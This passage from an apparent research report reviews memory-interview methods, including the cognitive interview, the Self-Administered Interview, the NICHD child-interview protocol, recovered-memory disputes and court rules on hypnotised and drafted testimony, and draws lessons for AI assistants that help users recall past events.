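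Counting details also doesn't measure how precise they are. A witness who says "a dark car" is more likely to be right than one who says "a navy Volvo", but is less useful to the police. Sparacino, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Quantity, accuracy, and precision*, compare cognitive and structured interviews on precision as well as the usual measures of quantity and accuracy. In a chat, a user who says "some time in the evening" may be giving the most exact answer her memory supports. If so, an assistant that presses her for the hour is asking her to guess.

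Fisher and Geiselman also tested whether their method made people easier to mislead, as some researchers suspected hypnosis did. Two men, one carrying a blue backpack, interrupted a class, argued with the experimenter and took away a projector. Two days later, 42 students wrote down what they remembered, half of them after hearing the four cognitive interview instructions. They then answered questions that included a true detail, a false one (such as a "green backpack") or neither. When the researchers later asked about these details directly, 60% of answers were right after a true detail and 10% after a false one. This gap between true and false details was 60 percentage points in the standard group and 40 in the cognitive interview group.

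So the instructions gave some protection, but false details still impaired the students' recall a lot. The students had recalled the incident in full before they encountered any suggestions, which is a good reason for an assistant to get the user's own account before asking about anything specific.

### Real witnesses

Laboratory films cause little stress, so researchers have also tested the method in police work. In the first field test, summarised by Fisher and colleagues, trained Miami robbery detectives obtained 50–60% more information than untrained colleagues did, and than they had obtained before training. Other witnesses confirmed 93% of the comparable details from interviews before training and 94.5% from those after it. These rates are reassuring, but witnesses to the same robbery can agree because they talked to each other or made the same mistake.

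A British study by Clifford and George is harder to interpret. They randomly assigned 28 officers to training in the cognitive interview, a method called conversation management, both or neither. Officers trained only in the cognitive interview asked more open questions afterwards and collected more details, but those trained in both methods did not improve. With so few officers in each group, chance could explain much of this pattern, but it also suggests that interviewers who are taught the method will not necessarily use it.

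In Israel, Ashkenazi and Fisher examined records of interviews with 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks. Security officers had first interviewed everyone using good standard techniques. They then interviewed half of them again in the same way and gave the other half a cognitive interview. The cognitive interviews produced an average of 42 new details, compared with 12 for the repeated standard interviews. Two senior investigators, who did not know which interview each detail came from, also rated the new details from the cognitive interviews as more useful. Because the study used old case files, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

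Of the 60 people, 58 remembered something new the second time. It is therefore normal for a user to return to an assistant with a detail she did not mention last week, and the delay is not a reason to distrust it. It matters more whether she came across the detail between the two conversations, including in the assistant's last reply.

### Writing an account alone

In all these trials, a person asked the questions. The closest precedent for remembering without an interviewer is the Self-Administered Interview, which Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Fisher introduced in 2009 for incidents with too many witnesses for the police to interview promptly. The witness follows written instructions to think back to the context, report everything and write a free account. She then follows prompts to add more about the people involved, sketch the scene and mention things she may have overlooked, such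 as the weather or how well she could see. Nobody reacts to her answers, so she gets none of the approval that strengthened invented details in the forced-confabulation experiments.

Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, pooled 19 studies. Two of the team, Gabbert and Hope, helped develop this written interview and share its copyright, though they provide it free to police and researchers. The table gives average differences, measured in standard deviations. The first column compares the written interview with other kinds of first account, mainly plain free recall. The second compares the later accounts of people who had completed the written interview with those of people who had not.

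| Measure | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 0.99 more | 0.56 more |
| Wrong details | 0.75 more | 0.32 fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Accuracy rate | 0.23 lower | 0.36 higher |

In first accounts, the written interview produced about 23 more correct details than free recall and about three more wrong ones, so roughly one in eight of the additional details was wrong. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average, but the change varied between studies. In a 2020 experiment led by Gabbert, correct details rose from 71 to 136 per person and errors rose from 6.3 to 12.1, so accuracy stayed at 92%. In a 2016 experiment led by Matsuo, correct details rose by half but errors almost tripled, and accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

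Horry and colleagues think that people who complete the written interview become more willing to report details they are unsure of, which would explain some of the extra details. The large gain in correct details also comes from comparisons with plain free recall. The gain over other structured questionnaires was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, although with three such comparisons the true figure could be much higher or lower. Many sensible sets of written prompts might do about as well.

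The benefit for later accounts may matter more for an assistant. A thorough early attempt to remember seems to strengthen the memory, and several studies found that people who had made one still recalled more correct details after being exposed to misleading information. Someone who has just seen a car crash would benefit from writing down everything she remembers before discussing it with an assistant or anyone else.

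This advantage depends on timing. Horry and colleagues included only studies in which people completed the written interview within about an hour of the event, and they cite research in which its benefit shrank after a delay of a day or more. A written interview cannot protect a childhood memory from decades of forgetting and family conversation that have already happened.

### Old and doubtful memories

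For an old personal memory, the safest parts of the cognitive interview are giving the user control, letting her finish and asking about what she has just described, because they leave the content to her. Their benefits for old memories are largely untested, but they carry little risk if the user brought up the event herself. If someone else suggested the event, even neutral prompts can help her elaborate a false memory, as the Irish mall study found.

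The instruction to "report everything" needs more care. In their version for sexual assault, Fisher and colleagues drop the instruction not to guess, because it can put pressure on victims and make them hold back useful details. Interviewers instead ask people to include details they are unsure of and to say that they are unsure. So far the evidence for this version is mainly favourable survey answers from investigators trained in it, and its designers call for proper measurements of accuracy. Asking for uncertain details makes sense for police, who can look for corroboration. With an assistant, the danger is that the uncertainty gets lost, so if the woman writes that her aunt was "maybe" in the garden, any summary should keep the "maybe".

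The same version asks people about each sense in turn, with questions such as "What if any visual images are you able to recall?" The words "what if any" make it easier to answer "none" than a prompt such as "Describe what you could hear", which implies that there is a sound to remember. Even with this wording, a long series of such questions could encourage a user to add sights and sounds to a faint memory that make it feel real.

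Asking for events in a different order seems less risky, but may not help much when a user remembers only two or three moments. When Fisher and Geiselman had children recall a film backwards, the children skipped large chunks, and the researchers recommended prompting them with "then what happened right before that?" A child can answer that question after watching a film, but someone recalling a family holiday from forty years ago may invent a link between two real memories to answer it.

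Context reinstatement is the hardest component to judge because it seems to account for much of the method's benefit but also involves forming a mental picture of the scene. *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021), which describes a chatbot that delivers a cognitive interview, cites work by Milne and Bull in which context reinstatement combined with "report everything" produced more recall than the other techniques used singly. The woman can picture the party from memory if she remembers it, but if she is unsure whether the argument took place, she may have to build that picture from general knowledge. Imagining an event can itself make people a little more confident that it happened.

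Restoring the context can also make false details of a real experience seem familiar. In experiments by Doss and colleagues, people studied pictures of objects against unrelated scenes, such as a shovel on a beach. Showing the beach again helped them recognise the shovel, but also made them more likely to accept a different shovel as the one they had seen. *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words* (Bayoud, Pierce and Gallo, 2026) reports the same pattern with lists of related words. After studying words such as "sour", "candy" and "sugar" against a background scene, people were more likely to think they had also studied "sweet" if the scene was shown again. They also claimed more often to recollect such words in detail. A strong warning that the background could mislead them reduced these errors, but also reduced the benefit for words they had studied.

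These experiments used words and pictures on a screen. The most direct test with personal memories, Sharman and Powell's *Do Cognitive Interview Instructions Contribute to False Beliefs and Memories?* (2012), instead found that the instructions had little or no effect on false beliefs or false memories. People first rated how confident they were that various childhood events had happened to them. Two weeks later, the researchers presented them with false events. For one event, people were told either to report everything or to reinstate the context. For another they were told to do both, and for a third they received no instructions.

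Given that result, a single request to think back probably does little harm. However, people gave their final ratings in the same session, so the study does not show what happens when someone pictures the scene again night after night. The worrying results come from experiments that combine imagery with other pressures. In one described by the police magazine Blue Line, interviewers told students that a caregiver had reported that they committed a crime when younger, and that the memory would return if they worked hard to visualise it. Such studies cannot separate the effect of the imagery from that of the caregiver's supposed report.

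The evidence for limiting context reinstatement is therefore indirect and mixed, and it supports caution more than a ban. A sensible test is whether the user already remembers being at the event. If she does, an assistant can ask her to think back to the place, using only details she has given. If she is asking whether the event happened at all, the assistant should not ask her to picture it, because a vivid image might seem to answer her question when it does not. Context reinstatement may well produce a strong sense of reliving an event, but *Journeying to the past*, a review of research on mental time travel, notes that studies have measured what people recall and not this feeling.

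The case against changed perspective is stronger, mainly because an assistant would lose little by leaving it out. Fisher and Geiselman tried the cognitive interview with children aged 7 to 12 who had seen a film of a robbery, and traced 31 of the children's 51 invented details to this technique. The children had reported what they guessed another person would have seen or done. Fisher and Geiselman still recommended the technique for adults, with whom they had found it reliable, but those adults were also describing a recent film. A woman who tries to picture an argument from ten years ago from her brother's point of view has no memory of what he saw. Imagining it may help her understand him, as long as neither she nor the assistant later treats what she imagined as a memory.

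## Field studies of child interviews and the NICHD protocol

When a child may have been abused, the child's own account is often the only evidence. In 2000, Yael Orbach and colleagues published a script for interviewing these children, which they had developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). Researchers have since studied how real interviews change when police officers and social workers follow the NICHD protocol. These field studies are the best evidence of what trained interviewers ask in real investigations, but researchers can rarely check whether the children's answers were true.

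### Why interviewers needed a script

By the late 1990s, after several notorious day-care cases, experts largely agreed on how to question a child. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues summarise the advice in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (2007). The interviewer should see the child promptly, introduce as little information as possible, begin with open prompts and leave yes/no questions until late. Interviewers endorsed this advice, but studies in six countries found that they rarely used open prompts, even after extensive training, and that many believed they were following the guidelines.

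Later records show the same pattern. Wolfman, Brown and Jose (2016), in *Talking Past Each Other*, classified 15,236 questions and comments from 103 interviews about sexual abuse in New Zealand. Invitations made up 7% of them, cued invitations 12%, directive questions 55% and option-posing questions 20%. Invitations made up 9% and option-posing questions 25% in a collection of forensic interviews from Los Angeles that researchers have used to train a program to classify questions. The New Zealand interviewers were specialists who had agreed to let researchers watch their recordings. People chatting with friends probably ask even fewer open questions, so a language model trained on ordinary writing and talk will have had few good examples to learn from.

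Closed questions are attractive partly because they nearly always get an answer. The New Zealand children responded to 96% of option-posing questions, compared with 83% of invitations. Wolfman and colleagues found that interviewers generally kept to the same style whether or not the child had just answered. This looks more like habit than interviewers deciding that open prompts don't work after a child meets "Tell me what happened" with silence. Interviewers also need particular facts, such as when an offence took place, and may see a direct question as the quickest way to get them.

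### The protocol, phase by phase

The protocol gives interviewers sentences to say and alternatives to try if those fail. Most of the wording quoted below comes from the *Revised Investigative Interview* (2021), a recent version issued by ISPCAN, an international child-protection society. The original has much the same phases but puts the ground rules before the rapport-building.

The interviewer introduces herself, points out the camera and explains that her job is to talk to children about things that have happened to them. She then teaches the ground rules by having the child practise them. She might ask, "What did I have for breakfast today?" If the child guesses, she explains that the child wasn't there, so the right answer is "I don't know". She might also call a five-year-old boy a two-year-old girl so that he can practise correcting her.

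Children need this practice because adults often ask them questions to test what they have learned, as *Conversational apprentices* (2006) points out. A child may therefore assume that the interviewer already knows what happened and wants the correct answer.

The evidence that ground rules work is mixed. According to the Department of Justice Canada, children are more likely to remember and apply a rule if they have practised it. McWilliams and colleagues, whose research appears in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Question Types in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2025), showed videos to 301 maltreated children aged four to seven and asked them about true and false details. Telling the children to say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right ones, including answers that corrected a false detail in the question. The 2021 script partly allows for this by having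 the interviewer add, after asking the child not to guess, that it is very important to tell her anything the child does know or remember.

To build rapport, the interviewer asks what the child likes to do. She then asks for a practice narrative, in which the child describes a recent pleasant event, such as a birthday party, from beginning to end. The event should be unrelated to the suspected abuse. The interviewer follows up with the same kinds of prompts she will use later, so the child learns how much detail to give. The exercise seems to train the interviewer too. The Department of Justice Canada cites research in which interviewers who used a practice narrative later asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were open-ended. In another study, two minutes of practice improved the accounts that 6- to 10-year-olds gave of a magic show.

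Next, the interviewer must raise the suspected abuse without describing it. She first says she understands that something may have happened, and invites the child to tell her everything about it. If this fails, she works through a list of prompts that each reveal a little more. She may mention that the child talked to a teacher, then that she has seen a bruise, and later ask whether anybody has been bothering the child. She briefly summarises the suspicion only at the end, leaving out the suspect's name. The recording then shows how much the child had heard before making an allegation. Small changes of wording also matter. In two studies cited by Department of Justice Canada, "Tell me what you came to talk to me about today" produced relevant details sooner than similar requests using "why".

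When the child makes an allegation, the interviewer asks for the whole story and prompts the child to continue with "And then what happened?" She can also ask for everything that happened between two moments the child has mentioned. She then uses cued invitations to return to particular details. In research by Lamb and colleagues, cues that named an action, such as "Tell me more about the touching", worked better at every age than cues that named a person or an object. In the garden-party chat, "Tell me what happened when it got heated" should therefore work better than "Tell me about your brother", which could lead to a description of his character.

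If something happened repeatedly, the interviewer asks about one occasion at a time, usually the first, the last or the one the child remembers best. This matters for family arguments too, because a woman whose brother often shouted may describe what he usually did unless she is asked about a particular argument.

The interviewer asks directive questions only when invitations bring out nothing more, and where possible she follows each answer with "Tell me more about that." She then takes a break, when she checks what is missing, writes down any option-posing questions she still wants to ask, and considers replacing them with more open ones. Writing each question down gives her a chance to notice what it would suggest to the child. If she does ask an option-posing question, such as whether anyone else was in the kitchen, and the child says yes, she follows up with another invitation.

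Before finishing, the interviewer asks who else knows and how they found out. The answers can reveal conversations where the child may have picked up details, which also helps with source monitoring. The interview ends with a few minutes on a neutral topic, such as what the child will do next.

Interviewers can also wait silently after a child answers. Department of Justice Canada describes an experiment with 105 children aged four to eight in which interviewers paused for up to ten seconds. Ninety percent of the children gave new information during the silences. A chat assistant usually replies as soon as the user sends a message, so she gets this pause only if she writes everything before pressing "send".

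### What changed in real interviews

Lamb and colleagues reviewed field studies from Israel, the United States, Britain and Canada, including the study Orbach and colleagues published with the protocol. Interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as they had in similar cases without it, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive prompts. Children still gave about a quarter of the details in response to these two riskier types. Most of the reviewers had helped design the protocol, but the same pattern appeared in all four countries.

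An Israeli study, *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002), tested whether interviewers could have improved as much without a script. It compared four kinds of training among 21 experienced interviewers, using 96 interviews conducted after training and 96 similar ones the same people had done in the six months before it. The table gives the average number of prompts per interview.

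| Training | Invitations, before and after | Option-posing questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long workshop | 5.2, 5.8 | 29.8, 30.6 |
| Workshop and scripted rapport-building | 5.3, 5.8 | 27.8, 33.0 |
| Full protocol, monthly meetings and individual feedback | 4.5, 18.9 | 24.3, 8.1 |
| Full protocol, a version for young suspects and monthly meetings | 7.0, 19.6 | 26.8, 12.7 |

A week of lectures and example videos barely changed the questions interviewers asked. Interviewers who had the full protocol and discussed recent interviews at monthly meetings changed their questions a great deal. Individual feedback had no clear additional benefit, although the group without it contributed only 17 interviews after training.

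The children did not say more overall after the interviewers were trained. Among interviewers who received individual feedback, the average was 289 details per interview before training and 268 afterwards. But the number that came from invitations, which are safer, rose from 51 to 142, while the number from option-posing questions fell from 56 to 20. This suggests that an assistant can ask fewer closed questions without learning less from the user.

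Because the script and the monthly meetings came together, the Israeli study cannot separate their effects. An American study, *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002), helps. Eight police officers had used the protocol for about a year, with feedback on every interview and regular group sessions. The study compared 37 of their interviews from this period with 37 from the six months after the supervision stopped.

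The officers' questioning got worse soon after the supervision ended. Under supervision, they made an average of 8.2 prompts before their first option-posing or suggestive question, compared with 4.3 afterwards. They also used fewer invitations, and the number of relevant details fell from 211 to 137. Part of the drop in details may reflect differences between the cases, because 24 of the supervised interviews concerned repeated abuse, compared with 14 of the later ones, and children with more incidents to describe may give more details. Those differences are less likely to explain the change in questioning, because all five officers with more than one interview in each period used a smaller share of invitations after the supervision ended.

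An assistant does not get out of practice in this way, but its developer can replace or retrain the underlying model. Good test results for one version's questions may therefore not hold for the next.

### Support for reluctant children

The original protocol works best with children who are willing to talk. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that more than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse when formally interviewed, including some whose abuse is confirmed by other evidence. Interviewers can make children more reluctant. Research cited in *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* (Tamm, Otzipka and Volbert, 2021) found that interviewers gave uncooperative children less support, and that the children then became more resistant.

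The revised protocol therefore puts more effort into building trust, both at the start and throughout the interview. The interviewer uses the child's name, thanks the child for talking and asks how the conversation feels so far. If a child is embarrassed, the interviewer can say that many children feel this way and offer to help. The interviewer can also stop and arrange another meeting.

This support has to be non-contingent, meaning the interviewer gives it whatever the child says. Department of Justice Canada advises praising effort and never the content of an answer. "Thank you for telling me" is safe if the child would also hear it after saying that nothing happened. If the interviewer becomes warmer only when the child mentions abuse, the child can learn which answers the interviewer wants. Approval of particular answers also strengthened invented details in the forced-confabulation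 experiments. An assistant could follow the same rule by thanking the woman for taking the time to think back, whether or not she remembers anything new.

*Allegation rates in forensic child abuse investigations* (Hershkowitz, Lamb and Katz, 2014) compared the standard and revised NICHD protocols in interviews with 426 children aged 4 to 13. Independent evidence confirmed the abuse in every case. Children were significantly more likely to report it when the interviewer used the revised protocol, so its extra support seems to help abused children disclose what happened.

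Tamm and colleagues object that no field test of the revised protocol has included children who were not abused. A technique that gets more children to make allegations could raise false reports as well as true ones, and a study of only confirmed cases would miss the false ones. Defenders point to a meta-analysis in which non-contingent support made children's answers more accurate. Tamm and colleagues reply that the meta-analysis covered many other techniques, often non-verbal ones such as a friendly manner, and did not test the protocol's own sentences. Some of those sentences, such as "I really want to know when something happens to children", could imply that the interviewer expects a disclosure.

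To test the sentences one by one, Tamm and colleagues asked 187 adults to imagine that the police were questioning them about a former teacher. Half imagined that he had abused them and half that he had not. Both groups found most of the sentences supportive, but felt that some, though written to reassure, pressured them to meet the interviewer's expectations. People imagining an interview may not react as they would in a real one, and the study did not measure memory or false reports.

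### Preschool children in Norway

Very young children are the hardest test for open prompts. Two studies from 2025 drew on real Norwegian interviews with preschoolers in cases that went to prosecution. The interviewers were police officers who had completed two specialist programmes of about 420 hours each, and had conducted at least 30 interviews with children before starting the second (Røed, Baugerud and colleagues, 2025, *"And Then He Hit Me"*). They used a Norwegian interview model that follows principles similar to the NICHD protocol's but has no published protocol.

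In *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, Johnson, Grung and colleagues (2025) analysed 256 of these interviews with children aged two to six. Only 2.7% of the 39,483 prompts about the alleged abuse were invitations of any kind. In 87.5% of the interviews, the officer never gave a general invitation such as "Tell me everything that happened". In the rest, it came on average after more than 120 exchanges about the suspected abuse.

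Yet invitations were productive when officers used them. Children gave relevant information in response to about 70% of general invitations and 83% of cued ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When an officer followed one cued invitation with another, the child added something new in 31 of 33 cases. Option-posing follow-ups did so only 26% of the time. Invitations also worked better earlier in the interview. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round, but its results are clear.)

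These success rates may overstate how well the prompts work. An officer can give a cued invitation only after the child has mentioned something, and may have chosen moments when the child was already talking. The children aged five and six also gave relevant information more often than the younger ones. Johnson and colleagues describe another study, of 299 preschoolers, in which children aged three and four answered directive questions slightly more informatively than open ones, while open prompts did better from age five.

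The Department of Justice Canada describes a compromise for the youngest children. The interviewer asks a simple, concrete question, such as "Where did you go first?", and then uses the answer in an invitation, such as "Tell me what happened at the toy store." This may also help an adult who finds "Tell me everything" too broad. The assistant still chooses the topic, but the user supplies the place and what happened there.

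Røed and colleagues studied 131 interviews in which the child reported abuse, with an average of 89 exchanges before the first report. Just before that report, the officer had asked a directive question in 49% of cases, a suggestive one in 28% and an option-posing one in 14%. Only one child first reported abuse in response to a general invitation, which was the officer's 110th prompt. A child who reports abuse after a long series of questions and then a suggestion may be revealing something true, or may be tired and giving the answer the officer seems to want. Prosecutors brought charges in all of these cases, but the researchers had no information about other evidence.

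### How accurate were the children?

Most field studies count question types and details because they have no independent record of what happened. They therefore show that interviewers asked better questions, but not whether children's answers were more accurate. The evidence that open prompts produce more accurate answers comes mainly from laboratory research. Lamb and colleagues cite a few field studies that did assess accuracy and reached the same conclusion. Some researchers also count contradictions, which are rare in children's answers to open prompts, but an untrue account can be consistent.

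Meta-analysis does not solve this problem. According to a summary by the National Children's Advocacy Center, Lavoie and colleagues combined 25 samples of children describing sensitive events and found that open questions elicited more disclosure than closed ones, by about half a standard deviation. The analysis did not measure how much of what the children disclosed was true.

In *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval*, Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt (2018) tested the revised protocol with 59 children aged 6 to 15, 27 of them autistic. The children took part in a filmed session of puzzles, pretend play and stories, and interviewers questioned them two weeks later and again after two months. Invitations and directive questions produced more detailed and more accurate answers than questions that offered options. The autistic children recalled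 fewer details than the others but were just as accurate. Supportive comments helped at the first interview but not at the second. The study supports the protocol's choice of questions, but the children had nothing to hide and the researchers had not tried to mislead them.

Yes/no questions can also produce false denials. Henderson, Lundon and Lyon studied interviews in which 112 maltreated children were asked about everyday events such as their last birthday. Questions like "Did you say anything?" made children twice as likely to deny that there was anything to report as questions like "What did you say?", and half as likely to give new information. But "What did you say?" assumes that the child spoke. This is safe for a birthday party, where almost everyone says something, but for an event that may not have happened, it has the same fault as Loftus's question about the barn. An assistant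 could reasonably ask the woman what she said during an argument she remembers, but not what her brother said in an argument she is unsure took place.

### From children to adults

The findings about interviewers carry over most easily, because the interviewers were adults. They knew the advice but still asked closed questions, as the Miami detectives had with adult witnesses. They also misjudged their own questioning. Developers therefore have to look at the questions a model asks, because a model that can explain why leading questions are harmful may still ask them.

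The order of questions probably applies to adults too, since research on the cognitive interview and on misleading questions supports the same order. Returning to an open prompt after a narrow question should also be safe for adults if their answer to the narrow question contains something they remember and not a guess.

The numbers from the child studies do not carry over to adults talking with an AI assistant. Preschoolers have particular difficulties, such as a tendency to choose the last option they hear, which fades with age. The studies also do not show how much an invitation from an assistant would improve an adult's account of an argument from ten years ago.

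Ground rules serve the same purpose when an AI assistant helps an adult remember, but they need a different form. An adult does not need to practise saying "I don't know" to a question about breakfast, and might find it patronising. Many users, however, are used to an assistant that can answer their questions, so they could treat its guess about their own past as information. A short reminder that the assistant was not there and may get things wrong would address this. The results from McWilliams and colleagues are a reason not to repeat the reminder so often that users hold back memories they are fairly sure of. Adults can probably also do without a practice narrative if the assistant explains how much detail would help.

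The revised protocol's methods for reluctant children transfer least well to AI assistants. Interviewers use them when there is already some reason to suspect abuse, and the most direct ones require independent evidence. An assistant usually has only what the user has typed. If a user asks whether something might have happened to her as a child, the assistant cannot know whether she is holding back a memory or has none. Telling her that it is safe to talk about it now would imply that there is something to tell.

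## Cases from courts and therapy

Interviewers and therapists have sometimes assured people that it was safe to talk about abuse when there may have been no abuse. Some of these cases ended in prison sentences or broken families, and courts and professional bodies wrote rules in response. The stakes were far higher than in any laboratory study, but nobody can rerun a case without that assurance to see what the person would have said.

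### The McMartin interviews

In 1983, a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, naming the teacher, listing sexual acts he might have committed and asking parents to question their children. Staff at a child-abuse centre in Los Angeles then interviewed several hundred children. The allegations eventually involved more than 350 children and seven daycare workers, according to *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, and led to the longest and most expensive trial in California's history, but no jury convicted anyone.

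Interviewers of that period asked leading questions and repeated direct ones because they believed that children find it very hard to disclose abuse. Many abused children do, but an interviewer who assumes this can treat every "no" as reluctance, and then nothing the child says can count against the suspicion.

In *More than suggestion* (1998), Garven, Wood and colleagues tested techniques from the McMartin transcripts on preschool children. A man visited a classroom, read a story and handed out treats. A week later, an interviewer asked the children whether he had done things he had not, such as throwing a crayon. Some children heard only suggestive questions. With others, the interviewer also claimed that classmates had already said yes, praised accusations, showed disappointment at denials and invited the children to speculate. The 36 children in the second group made 58% of the possible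 accusations, compared with 17% for the 30 who heard only suggestive questions. The interviews took less than five minutes.

A follow-up with 120 children aged five to seven, *Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), tested the praise and disapproval on their own. Children who received them made 35% of the false allegations about a visitor, compared with 12% in the control group. These children also said yes to 52% of questions about fantastic events, such as a helicopter taking them away from school, compared with 5% in the control group. They kept to their answers in a second interview, after the praise had stopped.

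Both experiments counted false reports rather than false memories, and a child may just have learned which answer pleased the adult. Adults are also harder to pressure than five-year-olds. But suggestive wording alone produced by far the smaller share of the false accusations, so a developer who checked only whether a model's questions were open or leading could miss most of the problem. An assistant that replies "many survivors describe exactly this" is acting much like an interviewer who tells a child that the classmates have already said yes.

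A similar case in New Jersey led to a legal remedy. Kelly Michaels, a preschool teacher, was sentenced to 47 years in prison after children testified that she had abused them. She served five years before an appeal court overturned the conviction. In 1994 the state's Supreme Court ruled that if the defence can point to evidence of suggestive interviewing, prosecutors must show before any new trial that the children's statements are still reliable. In a brief filed in the case, part of which appears on the website Famous Trials, social scientists described how researchers had recently moved from testing single misleading questions about dull events to testing whole interviews under more realistic conditions. A judge can assess a whole interview only if somebody kept a good record of it.

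### Memories recovered in therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, many adults who entered therapy for problems such as depression or eating disorders came to remember childhood sexual abuse they had not remembered before. Some therapists took the symptoms as signs of forgotten abuse and searched for memories of it with hypnosis, guided imagery or dream interpretation. Some patients sued their parents, and others later decided that the abuse had never happened and sued their therapists.

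In *The Reality of Repressed Memories* (1993), Loftus questioned whether people can push years of abuse out of awareness and later recover it accurately. She suggested that therapists and self-help books might have supplied some of the memories. Otgaar, Howe, Patihis and colleagues developed this criticism in *The Return of the Repressed* (2019), arguing that people generally remember trauma well, often better than they would like, and that "dissociative amnesia", a diagnosis still in use, is repression under another name. The critics also rely on studies in which researchers implanted false memories, although the suggested events were much milder than abuse.

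Patihis and Pendergrast (2019) surveyed 2,326 American adults, and 5% reported recovering memories of abuse in therapy that they had not had before. People whose therapist had raised the possibility of repressed memories were about 20 times as likely to report this as those whose therapist had not. Suggestion would produce this pattern, though therapists may also have raised the subject mainly with patients who already suspected abuse. The survey relied on people's recollections of their therapy and could not establish whether the abuse took place.

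Chris Brewin and others who defend delayed recall accept that therapists can create false memories. In *Tilting at Windmills* (2021), Brewin argues that critics attack a version of repression that few researchers hold, and that people can lose access to a painful memory for years through ordinary processes such as avoiding reminders of it. In the best-known evidence for delayed recall, Linda Williams (1994) interviewed 129 women whose childhood abuse appeared in hospital records from 17 years earlier, and 38% did not mention the recorded abuse. Some had been too young to form a lasting memory, and others may have remembered but preferred not to say. When Goodman and colleagues (2003) questioned 175 people with documented histories of abuse, 81% reported it, which suggests that complete forgetting is less common than Williams's figure implies.

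Andrews, Brewin and colleagues (1999) asked British therapists about 236 clients who had recovered memories of abuse or other trauma. The therapists reported some corroboration in 41% of cases. In 78%, the first memory had come back before therapy, or before the responding therapist used any technique for recovering memories. These figures weaken the claim that therapy created most such memories, but they rely on reports from therapists, who had rarely seen the corroborating evidence themselves.

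Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues (2007) looked for corroboration themselves, for example by asking whether other people had reported abuse by the same person. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse, 37% of those who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recovered their memories during therapy. The therapy group was small, and a lack of corroboration does not prove that a memory is false, since abusers usually make sure there are no witnesses. The result still suggests that how a memory came back is a better guide to its reliability than how long it was missing.

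The two sides therefore disagree less than the name "memory wars" implies. Both accept that some people remember real abuse after a long gap and that others come to remember abuse that never happened. They disagree about how often each occurs and whether explaining how people forget trauma requires a separate theory. Settling the question of theory would help an assistant little, because neither side has a test that can tell whether a particular user's memory is true.

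Professional bodies have based their advice on what clinicians and memory researchers agree on. An American Psychological Association working group, split between the two, agreed in 1996 that most people abused as children remember at least part of the abuse, that long-forgotten memories can return, and that people can form convincing memories of events that never happened. The association's public guidance adds that no set of symptoms proves that someone was abused, and that a competent therapist will admit that they cannot tell a true memory from a false one without other evidence. In 1997, Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists advised its members not to use techniques intended to uncover past abuse that a patient does not remember.

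This advice still lets a clinician listen to a patient who does remember something. This matters because wrongly dismissing a memory also does serious harm. A woman whose therapist doubts her account of real abuse may never tell anyone again, and may go on leaving her own children with the man who abused her. A false memory can send an innocent person to prison, leave the patient grieving over childhood abuse that never happened, and make people less likely to believe later true accounts.

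People also confuse remembering abuse late with disclosing it late. Many victims of childhood abuse have always remembered it but tell nobody until they are adults. If a user writes that she has never told anyone about her abuse, her silence is no reason to suspect that the memory is new.

### Testimony after hypnosis

American courts faced the same problem when the police hypnotised witnesses. Hypnosis tends to make people report more details, both right and wrong, and feel more confident in all of them. Their confidence makes it hard for a jury to notice the errors.

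States took two main approaches to testimony from hypnotised witnesses. In *State v. Hurd* (1981), New Jersey admitted it if the hypnotist had followed safeguards. The hypnotist had to be an independent professional, take down the witness's own account before the session, record all their contact and keep other people out of the room. California's Supreme Court was stricter. In *People v. Shirley* (1982), it barred hypnotised witnesses from testifying about the events they had discussed under hypnosis. The state's legislature later let them testify to what they had remembered before hypnosis, if someone had recorded it then.

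Vickie Rock, the defendant in *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), had shot her husband during a fight but could not remember exactly how. After hypnosis, she recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun went off when he grabbed her arm. An expert then found that the gun was defective and could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. The Arkansas courts still excluded everything she had not remembered before the hypnosis.

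The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a blanket ban of this kind violated her right to testify in her own defence. It did not find hypnosis reliable, and it left states free to exclude hypnotically refreshed testimony from other witnesses. New Jersey gave up its safeguards in 2006 and now excludes such testimony from everyone except defendants. In 2023, Texas, where the police had used hypnosis for decades, passed a law against such evidence in criminal trials.

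The gun in Rock's case shows that a memory can emerge by a dubious method and still be accurate. Physical evidence helped her. Without such evidence, the courts' most useful tool has been the record made before the hypnosis, because it separates what the witness already remembered from what came later.

### Witness statements in the witness's own words

Lawyers can also change a witness's account by drafting it. In 2019, a working group of judges and lawyers in England found that witness statements in commercial cases usually went through many drafts and ended up far from the witness's own words, according to the law firm TLT's *The future of witness statements in the Business and Property Courts*. The courts responded with *Practice Direction 57AC*, which covers trial witness statements signed from 6 April 2021 in the courts that hear most large business disputes.

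Its appendix contains a short theory of memory that any psychologist quoted so far would recognise. Judges are to treat memory as "fluid and malleable" and open to alteration without the person noticing. The practical rules follow from this:

- Lawyers should use open questions as much as possible, and must not use leading questions on important disputed matters. The definition of a leading question includes one that puts "information into the mind" of a witness.
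- They should keep a full record of the interview, and the statement should not go beyond it.
- They should prepare as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly going back over a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection".
- Witnesses must list the documents they looked at. On important disputed points, they should also say how well they remember and whether a document refreshed their memory.

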